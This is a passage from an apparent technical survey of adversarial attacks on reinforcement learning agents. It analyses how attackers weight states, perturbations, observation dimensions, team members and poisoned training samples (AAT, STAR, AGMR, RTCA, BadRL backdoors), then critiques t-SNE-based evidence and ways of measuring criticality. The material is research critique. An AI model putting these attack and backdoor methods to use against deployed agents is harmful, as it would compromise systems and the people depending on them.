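where $\pi_\theta$ is the intention policy, $\pi_\nu$ is the undisturbed victim and $Q_\phi$ predicts the reward for the attacker's goal. The score estimates how much the attacker loses if it leaves the victim alone for one step and the intention policy then takes over. Suppose the intended action has a value of 8. If the victim's normal action has a value of 3, the state scores 5, and if it has a value of 7.9, the state scores 0.1. After setting negative scores to zero and scaling the rest to the same average as the learned weights, an attacker could use them without any outer optimisation. Equal success would make the extra machinery hard to justify.

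The comparison should also account for the extra computing time spent learning the weights, which an unweighted attacker could use for more training steps. Bai and colleagues say that the weighting function improves the attack's final performance, so a fair test would compare both versions at equal computing time and again after both have stopped improving.

None of RAT's experiments limits the number of attacked steps. Its success rates therefore cannot be compared with results from the left-turn study, where two or three attacks per episode were enough to cause collisions, or from Lin and colleagues' Atari experiments, which attacked 25% of steps. An attacker trained under such a limit would also have to learn what the victim does between attacks, so its weights might rank states quite differently from those of an attacker that can correct the victim at every step.

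## Weights on perturbations, parts of an observation, agents and training samples

RAT assigns weights to states. An attacker can also rank the perturbations available in one state, the numbers in an observation, the members of a team, or the samples from which a victim learns. Most of the attacks in this section perturb every step. They use weights to direct the attacker's effort within each step, rather than to choose when to attack or to set how much a state counts in a training loss.

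### Ranking perturbations by their advantage

In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) train an attacker entirely on recorded attacks. Their Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT) takes the latest states, disturbances and victim actions, over windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps, and outputs the next disturbance. Its 40,000 training trajectories come in equal parts from five sources: the fast gradient sign method, random noise, and three methods that select when to attack, including the strategically-timed attack and EDGE. Some trajectories harmed the victim greatly and others very little, so copying them all equally would produce a mediocre attacker.

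AAT therefore labels each recorded disturbance $\delta$ with its advantage, which measures how much more harm it does than the alternatives in the same state. Two networks supply the estimate. $Q$ predicts the attacker's return after a particular disturbance, and $V$ gives a reference value for the state. $V$ is trained by expectile regression, which minimises

$$L_\sigma(\nu)=\big|\sigma-\mathbb 1(\nu<0)\big|\,\nu^2,\qquad \nu=Q-V.$$

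With $\sigma=0.5$ this is ordinary averaging. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the loss penalizes estimates below the target far more than estimates above it, so $V$ rises towards the $Q$-value of the best disturbance in the data. Suppose a state has two equally common disturbances with $Q$-values of 10 and 0. At $\sigma=0.9$, $V$ is 9, and the advantages are 1 and −9.

As printed, both networks also take the victim's action as an input. If that is the action the disturbed victim took, the advantage is meaningless, because once the action is given, the disturbance that led to it has no further effect on the reward or the next state. The method makes sense with the $V$ used in the paper's proof, which depends only on the state.

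The "weighted advantage" is the advantage $A$ squeezed into a limited range:

$$\tilde A=\frac{A}{1+\lambda|A|}.$$

It always lies between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, the advantages of 1 and −9 become 0.5 and −0.9. The ranking stays the same, but a wildly wrong estimate can no longer dominate. He and colleagues describe the effect on generation as

$$P(\delta\mid\text{history},s,\tilde A)\;\propto\;P(\delta\mid\text{history},s)\,e^{\omega\tilde A}.$$

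With $\omega=2$, the probability of the better disturbance in the example rises from 50% to 94%. With the raw advantages it would rise to almost 100%, which is too high if the value of 10 was an error. During an attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and AAT generates a disturbance to match it.

A theorem in the paper gives a better performance guarantee for the squeezed advantage, but it assumes that squeezing does not increase the largest estimation error. This assumption is plausible when the estimates are poor but false when they are good, because squeezing a correct advantage estimate of 10 introduces an error of about 9.

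### What the weighted advantage gained

He and colleagues compared squeezed with ordinary advantages in six Atari games. These are the scores of DQN victims when the attacker had full access to them:

| Game | Undisturbed | Ordinary advantage | Weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 356 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 19.8 | −19.8 | −21.0 |
| Seaquest | 2,385 | 19.3 | 18.3 |
| Qbert | 17,891 | 69.4 | 50.6 |
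| Space Invaders | 1,005 | 70.2 | 59.6 |
| Chopper Command | 3,556 | 400 | 409 |

Across four kinds of victim, the weighted version did more damage in 20 of 24 comparisons. The improvement is consistent but tiny compared with the damage both versions do. In the black-box tests, the weighted version did more damage in all 24 comparisons, but these figures are less reliable. For the DQN victim in Qbert, the black-box score is about 599 in the ablation but 50.56 in the main results, the same number as for the white-box attack.

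Another ablation replaced advantages with the remaining return, the label that Decision Transformers use. In Breakout, the two versions learned at the same pace for about 1,000 iterations, then the advantage version pulled ahead. It also did better in Pong and Chopper Command. This ablation is the more informative one because a return reflects everything that follows a disturbance, whereas an advantage can identify one effective disturbance in an otherwise failed attack.

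The quality of the recordings still strongly affects the attack. He and colleagues trained AAT on 20,000 trajectories of each of three kinds: attacks that had cut the victim's reward by more than 80%, by 50 to 80%, or by less than 50%. In Seaquest, victims scored 354 to 360 points when AAT was trained on the first kind and 360 to 393 when it was trained on the second, so middling data were nearly as good. With the third kind, victims scored 2,326 to 2,468. Two of the four victims normally score less than that, so the attack achieved nothing against them. Advantages can only identify the best disturbance among those already tried. The researchers did not include the return-based version in this test, so it is unclear how much of the success with middling data is due to the advantages.

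AAT's lead over timed attacks is hard to interpret because AAT disturbs every step, while timed attacks deliberately skip some. In Breakout, the DQN victim scored 6.6 points under AAT and 57.7 under the strategically-timed attack. The "deceptive policy" attack of Qiaoben and colleagues is a fairer comparison. It did marginally better than AAT against that victim, holding it to 6.4 points, and clearly worse against the other three victims.

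### Weighting whole trajectories

Ordinary offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a task from stored data, has the same problem of mixed quality. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, address it by sampling good trajectories more often. Nobody attacks anyone in their setting. If trajectory $i$ has return $G_i$, its probability of being sampled is

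$$p_i\propto e^{G_i/\alpha}.$$

Suppose 95 trajectories have a return of 0.1 and five have a return of 0.9. Uniform sampling draws the high-return trajectories 5% of the time, and weighted sampling with $\alpha=0.2$ raises their share to 74%. Many offline algorithms keep the new policy close to the behaviour in the data, and weighted sampling moves that reference point towards the high-return trajectories. A high return may only reflect an easy starting state, so a variant subtracts the estimated value of that state from the return.

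This weight sets how much a trajectory counts in training and is the same for all of its steps. RAT's loss weights can differ between states, and AAT's advantages can differ between disturbances in the same state. A single weight per trajectory takes little compute and, in its basic form, needs no value network. If used to train an attacker, it would also reinforce every useless disturbance in a successful episode and suppress every good one in a failed episode. This problem is worst when success depends on a few steps.

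### Concentrating a change on part of the observation

Some attackers weight the components of an observation instead. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without hitting hazards. Spreading a perturbation over all its sensor readings made it wander slightly. Putting most of the same perturbation budget into the front readings drove it into hazards, and it never reached the goal. The researchers picked the important readings by hand, and the paper's figure shows only one run of each attack.

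Their attack, STAR, learns the choice. A network outputs a binary mask $M(s)$ that marks each dimension of the observation as critical or redundant, and the disturbance is

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\big[\beta M(s)+(1-\beta)(1-M(s))\big]\odot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each dimension separately and $J$ measures how far the victim's action departs from its normal one. With $\beta=0.75$, critical dimensions change by $0.75\varepsilon$ and the others by $0.25\varepsilon$. The gradient supplies only the direction of each change. Reinforcement learning trains the mask to lower the victim's reward, with an additional term for the randomness of both policies.

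The victims were two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, trained to run forwards. Each observes 34 numbers that give the height, orientation and velocity of the body and the angles and speeds of 12 joints. The table shows how much each attack reduced the average reward per step over 20 episodes.

| Attack | Aliengo | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 13.0% | 17.0% |
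| Best other gradient attack | 28.4% | 31.5% |
| STAR | 33.9% | 37.4% |

The paper reports larger reductions for ANYmal, including 45.4% for STAR, because it divides the lost reward by Aliengo's normal reward. The figures above use ANYmal's normal reward. STAR's lead over the next-best attack is about two standard errors for Aliengo and four for ANYmal, so the ANYmal result is fairly reliable, at least for the one attacker that was trained.

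The experiments don't show whether the mask explains STAR's advantage. STAR trains on the victim's reward, while the attacks it is compared with all come from image classification and try to change the victim's current action. A reward-trained attacker without a mask, such as SA-RL or PA-AD, might have done as well. The paper's "Ablation Study" varies $\varepsilon$ but never removes the mask or shuffles it among the dimensions.

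The theory behind STAR does not fill this gap. STAR's design is based on a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a successful attack, and both use the sum of the changes in the victim's action probabilities over all actions. This sum is always zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after an attack. Every attack therefore meets the necessary condition, and only an attack that changes nothing meets the sufficient one.

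A second paper by the same group, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025), introduces AGMR, which adjusts $\beta$ automatically. It compares the average size of the gradient in the critical dimensions, $g_c$, with that in the redundant ones, $g_r$:

$$\beta=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{g_c}{g_c+g_r}\right).$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the sigmoid of a fraction between 0 and 1, so it lies between 0.5 and 0.73. This range is inconsistent with the paper's claim that $\beta$ approaches 1 when the critical dimensions dominate. It also means that a critical dimension changes at most about 2.7 times as much as a redundant one.

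ANYmal ran on three terrains under AGMR, for ten episodes each:

| Terrain | Undisturbed reward | Best other attack | AGMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.975 | 0.777 ± 0.197 | 0.623 ± 0.328 |
| Hills | 0.920 | 0.769 ± 0.207 | 0.698 ± 0.181 |
| Obstacles | 0.881 | 0.588 ± 0.458 | 0.486 ± 0.572 |

AGMR had the lowest average in all three comparisons, but with so few episodes and such large spreads, none of its leads is statistically convincing. On flat ground, the robot fell four times each under AGMR and two competing methods. This paper's ablation also varies only $\varepsilon$.

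STAR's masks concentrated on the orientation of the body and the front legs, and they changed periodically, perhaps in step with the robot's gait. A joint may matter when its foot is about to land and hardly at all while the foot swings forward.

### Choosing which members of a team to disturb

When agents work as a team, an attacker may be able to reach only one or two at a time. In *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Liu choose new victims at every step. Their method, RTCA, first learns a joint action value $Q(s,a^1,\dots,a^N)$ by watching the team play with some random exploration. At each step, it looks for the $m$ agents, and the actions for them, that would make this value lowest if the others acted normally. It then uses the fast gradient sign method to alter those agents' observations and provoke the chosen actions.

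RTCA scores each agent and action as a pair. An agent is critical if at least one of its actions would badly hurt the team, even if most of its mistakes would be harmless. But the values come from undisturbed play, so they leave out the effect of later attacks.

The search uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines them. Zhou and Liu use 400 candidates. In a team of eight with about 14 actions each, there are only about 112 choices of one victim and one action, so the attacker could check them all. The search becomes useful with more victims.

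The tests used StarCraft battles and teams trained with two standard algorithms, QMIX and VDN. The maps are named after their units, so "8m" has eight identical marines and "3s5z" has three Stalkers and five Zealots. The table shows how often the team won when an attack disturbed one agent at each step. The rival attacks chose that agent at random.

| Map and team | Undisturbed | Fast gradient sign | PA-AD | RTCA |
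|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m, QMIX | 97% | 90% | 77% | 84% |
| 8m, VDN | 100% | 68% | 87% | 68% |
| 2s3z, QMIX | 97% | 65% | 87% | 52% |
| 2s3z, VDN | 90% | 45% | 48% | 52% |
| 3s5z, QMIX | 90% | 65% | 65% | 32% |
| 3s5z, VDN | 84% | 42% | 52% | 6% |
| 3s6z, QMIX | 90% | 61% | 48% | 35% |

RTCA's advantage is large in 3s5z and absent in 8m, where the agents are interchangeable and a random choice is often good enough. With 32 episodes per test, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

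No test applied RTCA's choice of action to a randomly chosen agent, so the value of choosing the victim was not measured separately. A test with more victims offers some indirect evidence. In 3s5z, RTCA lowered the team's reward slightly more than PA-AD did with four victims, but less with six or eight. With all eight agents attacked, there is no victim to choose, and the rest of RTCA's method did worse than PA-AD. RTCA's lead with one victim therefore probably comes from choosing the right agent. However, PA-AD was trained with every agent under attack, which suits it to the tests with more victims.

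The value function matters as much as the search. When Zhou and Liu replaced the value function they had learned with the VDN team's own, the team won 42% of its 3s5z battles instead of 6%. A team's own value function comes from training in which every agent acts well, so it can be inaccurate about what happens after a mistake. Cutting the search population from 400 to 10 raised the QMIX team's win rate only from 32% to 39%.

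Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, choose both which agents to attack and when to start. Their attacker changes actions directly. It first attacks one agent, then the teammates whose behaviour changes most in response, since these are probably the ones helping it. It chooses the starting step using a planning model that predicts how much an attack would lower the team's value over the following steps. The first attack therefore has the same role as the attack on $s_2$ in the worked example.

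### Choosing which training samples to alter

A backdoor attacker must decide which of the victim's training samples to alter. Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL*, select them by what they call the attack value of a state:

$$V_A(s)=Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))-Q^*(s,a^\dagger),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $Q^*$ gives its action values and $a^\dagger$ is the action the backdoor should provoke. This is the advantage of $a^\dagger$ with its sign reversed. It differs from Torrey and Taylor's gap because the attacker has settled on one wrong action in advance, so a state in which some other action would be disastrous gets no credit for that. The opening position in Breakout, for instance, is a poor choice because little depends on the action there.

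BadRL alters a sample only if its attack value ranks near the top of those seen so far. Rescaling the rewards does not change this ranking, so BadRL avoids one difficulty with the fixed threshold $\beta$ of Lin and colleagues. The attacker does not know the victim's learning algorithm, but it needs a simulator of the task to estimate $Q^*$.

Cui and colleagues report that BadRL achieved a higher success rate than the earlier attack TrojDRL while altering 0.003% of the training samples instead of 0.025%. In a training run of ten million steps, that would be 300 samples instead of 2,500. BadRL needs fewer samples partly because it chooses which states to attack and partly because it adapts the trigger pattern to each observation, while TrojDRL uses a fixed pattern. The difference in sample counts therefore overstates the effect of choosing states alone.

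The attacker uses the attack value to select training samples and, after training, to decide when to attack. The attacker then shows the trigger only in states where the attack value is high.

### Combining these weights with weights on time

A mask over dimensions is the easiest to combine with timing, because one limit on total change can cover both. For a robot with 34 readings and an episode of 400 steps, an attacker who spreads the budget $B$ of Kumar and colleagues evenly over all readings and steps can change each reading by $B/\sqrt{13{,}600}$ at each step. Concentrating the budget on ten readings during 25 steps allows changes of $B/\sqrt{250}$, about 7.4 times as large. A learned mask could concentrate the budget this way if its values could reach zero, but STAR and AGMR always leave some disturbance on every dimension.

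For teams, the natural unit of attack is one agent disturbed for one step. RTCA with one victim uses 100 units in 100 steps. It could use the same number to disturb four agents during the 25 steps in which its joint value predicts the greatest loss, but its value function would first have to account for the remaining units.

AAT's advantages are not well suited to deciding when to attack, because they compare each disturbance with a reference close to the best one in the data. The best advantage is therefore near zero in every state, however much a disturbance could affect the outcome there. A timing score would have to compare the best disturbance with no disturbance, $Q(s,\delta_{\text{best}})-Q(s,0)$, and AAT's training data would need enough undisturbed steps to estimate the second term. The trajectory weights of Hong and colleagues could multiply a state weight such as RAT's in a training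 loss, but the product would still not determine when to attack.

The budgets behind the published results have no common unit:

| Method | Limit on the disturbance | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AAT | Length of the whole change at most 1.5 in Atari | Every step |
| STAR | 0.025 or 0.1 per reading, before masking | Every step |
| AGMR | 0.125 per reading, before masking | Every step |
| RTCA | 0.1 per feature | One or two agents at every step |
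| BadRL | Share of training samples altered | Training, with sparse triggers later |

Even numbers that look alike measure different things. AAT's limit of 1.5 covers all 28,224 pixel values in four Atari frames together, so a change spread evenly over them is less than 0.009 per value. AGMR's limit of 0.125 looks smaller but applies to each joint angle or speed separately. BadRL's training samples are even less comparable, because using fewer of them doesn't let an attacker add more disturbances once the victim is running.

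## Picturing the weights and checking them against trajectory quality

RAT's ablation found a small and uncertain gain from the weights, but it does not reveal which states receive high weights or whether those states matter. Bai and colleagues approach this question with two plots. They took five versions of the disturbed policy from successive stages of training and ran 100 trajectories with each. The weighting function then gave every state its weight, which turned each trajectory of $T$ steps into a trajectory weight vector:

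$$w=\big(h(s_1),h(s_2),\dots,h(s_T)\big).$$

For the first plot, Bai and colleagues used t-SNE to place the 500 vectors on a plane. Vectors from the same policy clustered together, with clear boundaries between policies, and they conclude that the weighting function can distinguish trajectories by quality. The second plot shows higher weights on more successful trajectories. These weights set how much each state counts in training the attacker, so the pattern would mean that the attacker learns mostly from successful attempts.

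The second plot is hard to interpret. The text describes success rates, but Bai and colleagues label the plot "Average Return". A single trajectory either succeeds or fails, so a success rate must be calculated over a group of trajectories, perhaps all 100 from one policy. In that case, the plot compares only five policies. Bai and colleagues also don't explain how they "normalized" the weights. Dividing each trajectory's weights by their own mean would remove any difference in average weight between trajectories, while scaling all 500 trajectories together would preserve it. They do not report the correlation between weight and quality.

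### How t-SNE arranges the vectors

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008 as a way to draw high-dimensional data on a plane while keeping close neighbours together. It starts by turning the distances from each vector $w_i$ to the others into probabilities:

$$p_{j\mid i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|w_i-w_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\big(-\|w_i-w_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}.$$

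Suppose three other vectors lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from $w_i$, and $\sigma_i=1$. Their probabilities are about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the entropy in bits, is about 1.7, so $w_i$ effectively has about 1.7 neighbours. The user chooses one perplexity for the whole plot, typically between 5 and 50, and the algorithm finds the $\sigma_i$ that gives each vector that perplexity. As a result, $\sigma_i$ is smaller in crowded regions than in sparse ones.

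The algorithm then combines the two directions into $p_{ij}=(p_{j\mid i}+p_{i\mid j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of vectors. It gives each vector a point $y_i$ on the plane and computes similar probabilities for the points:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

Finally, it moves the points by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch

$$\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

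Plotting close neighbours far apart raises this sum sharply, but an error in the distance between two distant vectors hardly changes it. The plot is therefore much more reliable about which vectors are neighbours than about the overall layout.

The algorithm never uses the policy labels, yet the vectors in RAT's plot group by policy, so the policies' weights must differ. The plot does not show how large the differences are or what causes them.

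### Distances, sizes and settings

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tested t-SNE on data with known structure. Two clusters came out about the same size, although one was ten times as spread out as the other, because $\sigma_i$ adapts to the local density. Another test used three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The clusters looked equally spaced at low perplexities and correctly spaced at a perplexity of 50. With 200 points in each cluster, no perplexity they tried gave the right spacing.

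A tight cluster in RAT's plot therefore does not necessarily contain similar trajectories, and neighbouring clusters do not necessarily come from similar stages of training. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that such misreadings are common.

A t-SNE plot also depends on its settings. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted 500 points of pure noise, a perplexity of 2 produced distinct clumps. They also plotted a knotted loop five times at that perplexity and got two unbroken circles and three loops with breaks in different places. Five runs at a perplexity of 50 gave consistent plots. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) reports that t-SNE can push points from the overlap of two groups to the edges of the clusters, which makes the groups look more separate than they are. Bai and colleagues don't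 report their perplexity or whether they repeated the plot.

Clumps of noise would not line up with the policies, so they cannot explain RAT's plot. The more serious problem is that t-SNE can show a wide gap between groups that differ only slightly. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's solutions unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential in the formula for $p_{j\mid i}$ by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within a policy and 4 between policies, so vectors from different policies are twice as far apart. Adding 99 makes the squared distances 100 and 103. The distances then differ by only 1.5%, but t-SNE has exactly the same solutions.

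Random variation in the weights has nearly the same effect. Suppose each weight fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 over 500 steps, and a later policy's weights are 0.05 higher at every step. The average squared distance between two weight vectors is 10 if they come from the same policy and 11.25 if they come from different ones, so distances between policies are about 6% larger. Most vectors would still have their nearest neighbours in their own policy, so t-SNE could draw two separate clusters, but the shift would not change which states on a trajectory have the highest weights.

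The silhouette score measures the separation on the original vectors instead. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is a vector's average distance to the others in its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the vectors in the nearest other group. It is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that barely differ. In this example it would be about 0.06.

A t-SNE plot could also fail to separate a few trajectories with very unusual weights from the rest. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent transactions with the others, while principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the directions of greatest variation, kept most of the fraudulent ones separate.

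*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) compares six methods on four datasets and finds that t-SNE preserved neighbours best, but principal component analysis and multidimensional scaling preserved the overall layout better. In a dataset of cells of different ages from a developing tissue, t-SNE showed mainly separate clusters and obscured the gradual development. RAT's training is also gradual, but its plot includes only five stages, which could leave gaps between them whichever method is used. Plotting ten trajectories from each of 50 stages would show whether the weights change smoothly or in jumps.

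### Keeping the time axis

A t-SNE plot cannot show when the weights are high. It can also misrepresent how similar two trajectories are, because it compares step 40 of one with step 40 of the other. Suppose the arm reaches the window handle at step 40 in one trajectory and at step 45 in another, and the weight is 1 at that step and 0 elsewhere. The distance between their weight vectors is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. A third trajectory that never reaches the handle has a weight of 0 throughout, so its distance from each of them is 1, which makes it closer to both than they are to each other.

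Plotting $h(s_t)$ over time beside frames from the video avoids this problem. A reader can check whether the weight peaks as the arm reaches the handle or only after the window has moved. Bai and colleagues already plot the learned and true rewards over time for four tasks, so they could add the weight to the same axes. A similar plot showed the weakness of the preference score in TORCS.

One curve may come from an unusual episode. A heat map shows many trajectories at once, with a row for each trajectory, a column for each time step and colour showing the weight. Sorting the rows by policy, and then by success within each policy, separates the comparison between policies from the comparison between successes and failures. If the arm reaches the handle at different times, shifting the rows so that this moment falls in the same column makes a shared peak visible. All rows need the same colour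 scale, because rescaling each row separately would make tiny variations in a nearly flat row look like strong peaks.

Heat maps also show variation within a trajectory that an average would hide. A trajectory with weights of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 in four successive phases has the same mean as one with a weight of 0.4 throughout, but only the first has a peak that could mark a critical moment.

### Why the policies separate

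The attacker improves during training, so later versions succeed more often, and they also visit different states. If the goal is to close a window, the window is usually open in early trajectories and usually closed in late ones. A weighting function that responds to the window's position would weight early and late trajectories differently, even if it had learned nothing about which states matter.

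An untrained network with random parameters would probably separate the policies too, since its output also varies with the state. Plotting its "weights" for the same 500 trajectories would be a simple control. The comparison also needs one fixed version of $h$ for all five policies. If $h$ came from the same training stage as each policy, the vectors could separate because $h$ had changed. The paper refers to "the weighting function", which suggests a single version, but does not specify which.

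The second plot has the same confound. Consider an invented example in which an early and a late policy each start from three positions, with many trajectories per position:

| Starting position | Early policy: mean weight | Early policy: success rate | Late policy: mean weight | Late policy: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

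The rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. In order of increasing weight, the six success rates rank 3, 2, 1, 6, 5 and 4. The squared differences from the ranks 1 to 6 add up to 16, so the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times16}{6\,(6^2-1)}\approx0.54.$$

The linear correlation is even higher, about 0.84. But within each policy the order is exactly reversed, and the correlation is −1. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The pooled correlation is positive only because the late policy has both higher weights and more success.

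These weights could still be useful for training despite the negative correlation within each policy. Position C is the hardest, and an attacker may learn most by concentrating on the cases it still gets wrong. RAT's outer loss favors weights that improve the attacker's next step and has no term that ties high weights to successful trajectories. Weights can therefore be useful without a positive correlation, and a positive correlation would not prove that they are useful.

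### Checking the relationship

The first check measures the correlation between trajectory weight and quality for one attacker policy and one weighting function. If weight and quality are unrelated, the rank correlation across 100 trajectories has a standard error of about 0.10, so values between −0.2 and 0.2 are consistent with chance. Averaging the correlations from five policies reduces the standard error to about 0.045. If an attacker succeeds in 99 of 100 episodes, success varies too little to be useful, and a graded measure such as the object's final distance from the target works better. Comparing trajectories from the same starting position removes differences in difficulty.

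The check should use new trajectories, with starting positions absent from the training data, because the weighting network may have overfit to the stored states. The analyst must also choose how to summarise each trajectory's weights, for instance by their mean or maximum. Making that choice on half of the new trajectories and testing it on the other half helps avoid mistaking a chance pattern for a real one.

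Shuffling the weights gives a baseline for the correlation. Weights must stay within their own policy, because shuffling across policies would also remove the confound and make the real result look better than it is. In the example, the mean weights can be rearranged within the two policies in $6\times6=36$ ways. The pooled correlation averages 0.77 over these arrangements. The real value of 0.54 is the lowest of the 36, so it is worse than chance, even though it looked encouraging on its own.

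Repeating the whole training with several random seeds tests whether the weights are reproducible. RAT's 500 trajectories seem to come from a single training run, so they cannot show how much the result depends on that run. The final weighting function from each run can be used to rank the same fixed set of states, and if the rankings disagree, the weights reflect the history of a particular run more than lasting properties of the states. Repeating t-SNE with new seeds tests only whether the plot is stable.

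The effective sample size $(\sum_t h_t)^2/\sum_t h_t^2$, used earlier to detect weights concentrated on too few states, also shows whether there are any differences worth studying. For a trajectory of $T$ steps, it equals

$$\frac{T}{1+v^2},$$

where $v$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If the weights vary by 10% of their mean over 500 steps, the effective number is 495, and "high-weight" states hardly stand out from the rest. If the standard deviation is three times the mean, the number is 50. Neighbouring states are often almost identical, so even those 50 may amount to only a few distinct situations.

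### High weights on successful trajectories

A weighting function could pass all of these checks without marking critical states. Suppose $h$ is 0.3 while the window is open and 0.9 once it is closed, and an episode lasts 500 steps. A trajectory that closes the window at step 100 has a mean weight of 0.78, one that closes it at step 300 has 0.54, and one that never closes it has 0.3. Mean weight then predicts success perfectly, even within one policy. But if an episode counts as a success as soon as the window closes, all the high weights fall on states where the outcome is already settled and no action matters. Averaging only the weights before the window closes would reveal the problem, because all three trajectories would have a mean of 0.3.

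Whether a state is critical depends on what would have happened after a wrong action there, and a successful trajectory does not show this. For example, a robot arm might grasp the handle at step 40 but have another chance at step 60 if it misses. Missing only at step 40 would not make the task fail, so that state is not critical, even if it has a high weight and the trajectory succeeded.

Testing whether the weights mark states where the attack matters requires an intervention. RAT normally disturbs the victim at every step, so an experimenter could switch the disturbance off in 20 high-weight, 20 low-weight or 20 random states and compare the attack success rates. If the weights do mark such states, success should fall most in the high-weight group and least in the low-weight group. With 100 episodes per group, success rates of 60% and 80% would differ by about three standard errors.

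Each pause changes the states that follow, so the experimenter has to set the weight thresholds in advance and apply them during the episode. High-weight states may also come in long runs. Twenty pauses in a row can do more damage than 20 scattered ones, so the random group should use runs of the same length.

The tests of ARCS and the Deep State Identifier compared selected states with random ones. Testing low-weight states as well would reveal critical states that were wrongly given low weights. Grushin and colleagues similarly criticize earlier tests, which intervened only where a score was high and so tended to overlook important moments with low scores.

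### Measuring true criticality

Grushin and colleagues avoid this by measuring true criticality, the average loss from random actions, at moments across the whole range of scores. Their agents are not under attack. For $n$ random actions starting at time $t$, the formula is

$$c(t,n;\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi}[R_\gamma]-\mathbb E_{\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma],$$

where $R_\gamma$ is the discounted reward from time $t$ onward and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the policy with those random actions. The experiments used $n=1$, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

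This definition measures the loss itself, unlike the variance of the outcomes. Grushin and colleagues give an example with 21 actions. If the agent's choice earns 100 and every other action earns −100, a random action earns about 190 less than the agent's choice on average, and the variance is about 1,814. If the rewards are instead evenly spaced from −100 to 100 and the agent picks the best, a random action earns only 100 less on average, but the variance is twice as large.

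They estimated criticality by replaying from the saved game at least ten times for each moment and each $n$, adding replays until the 95% confidence interval extended no more than 0.2 either side of the average. In Pong, where a point is worth 1, this still leaves an uncertainty of up to a fifth of a point. They counted rewards for 459 steps, since with $\gamma=0.99$ any later reward has less than 1% of its original weight. Measuring 1,000 moments for each of four agents took about a week on one computer, which is far too slow for use during play.

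Grushin and colleagues used the measurements to calibrate the preference-based scores discussed earlier. Because these scores are low at most moments, they took half of the 1,000 moments from random times and half from across the range of scores, so that both high and low scores had enough data. For each $n$, they smoothed the measured losses at similar scores and found the level that 95% of them did not exceed. They then raised the resulting curve wherever it fell as the score increased.

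The safety margin is the largest tested $n$ for which this level stays within a tolerated loss, provided the levels for all smaller tested $n$ do too. Suppose the levels at a certain score are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 for 1, 2, 4 and 8 random actions. The margin is then 4 if the tolerated loss is 1, and 2 if it is 0.5. The condition on smaller $n$ matters because more random actions do not always do more damage. One Pong agent sometimes lost a second point after the random actions had stopped, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

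Grushin and colleagues checked the 95% levels on 200 moments held out from calibration. Across two games, two agents per game and six values of $n$, the measured loss stayed within the level in 93% to 100% of cases. With 200 moments, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the calibration worked about as well as intended. However, a score unrelated to criticality could also pass this test. Its 95% level would be the same everywhere and would still hold 95% of the time, but the score would be useless because every moment would have the same safety margin.

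A second test checked whether the margins shrink when the agent is in danger. The table gives average margins over 100 episodes of Beamrider:

| Agent and tolerated loss | Whole episode | 4 steps before death | 2 steps before | 1 step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X, 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| APE-X, 1.0 | 4.72 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| A3C, 0.5 | 3.09 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| A3C, 1.0 | 9.20 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 |

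The A3C agent's margins were already low four steps before death, while the APE-X agent's were still close to average. The 47% mentioned earlier is the share of the A3C agent's deaths that came right after a score in its top 5%. For APE-X, the share was 22%. Both are well above the 5% expected by chance, but a warning one step ahead leaves a human supervisor little time to act.

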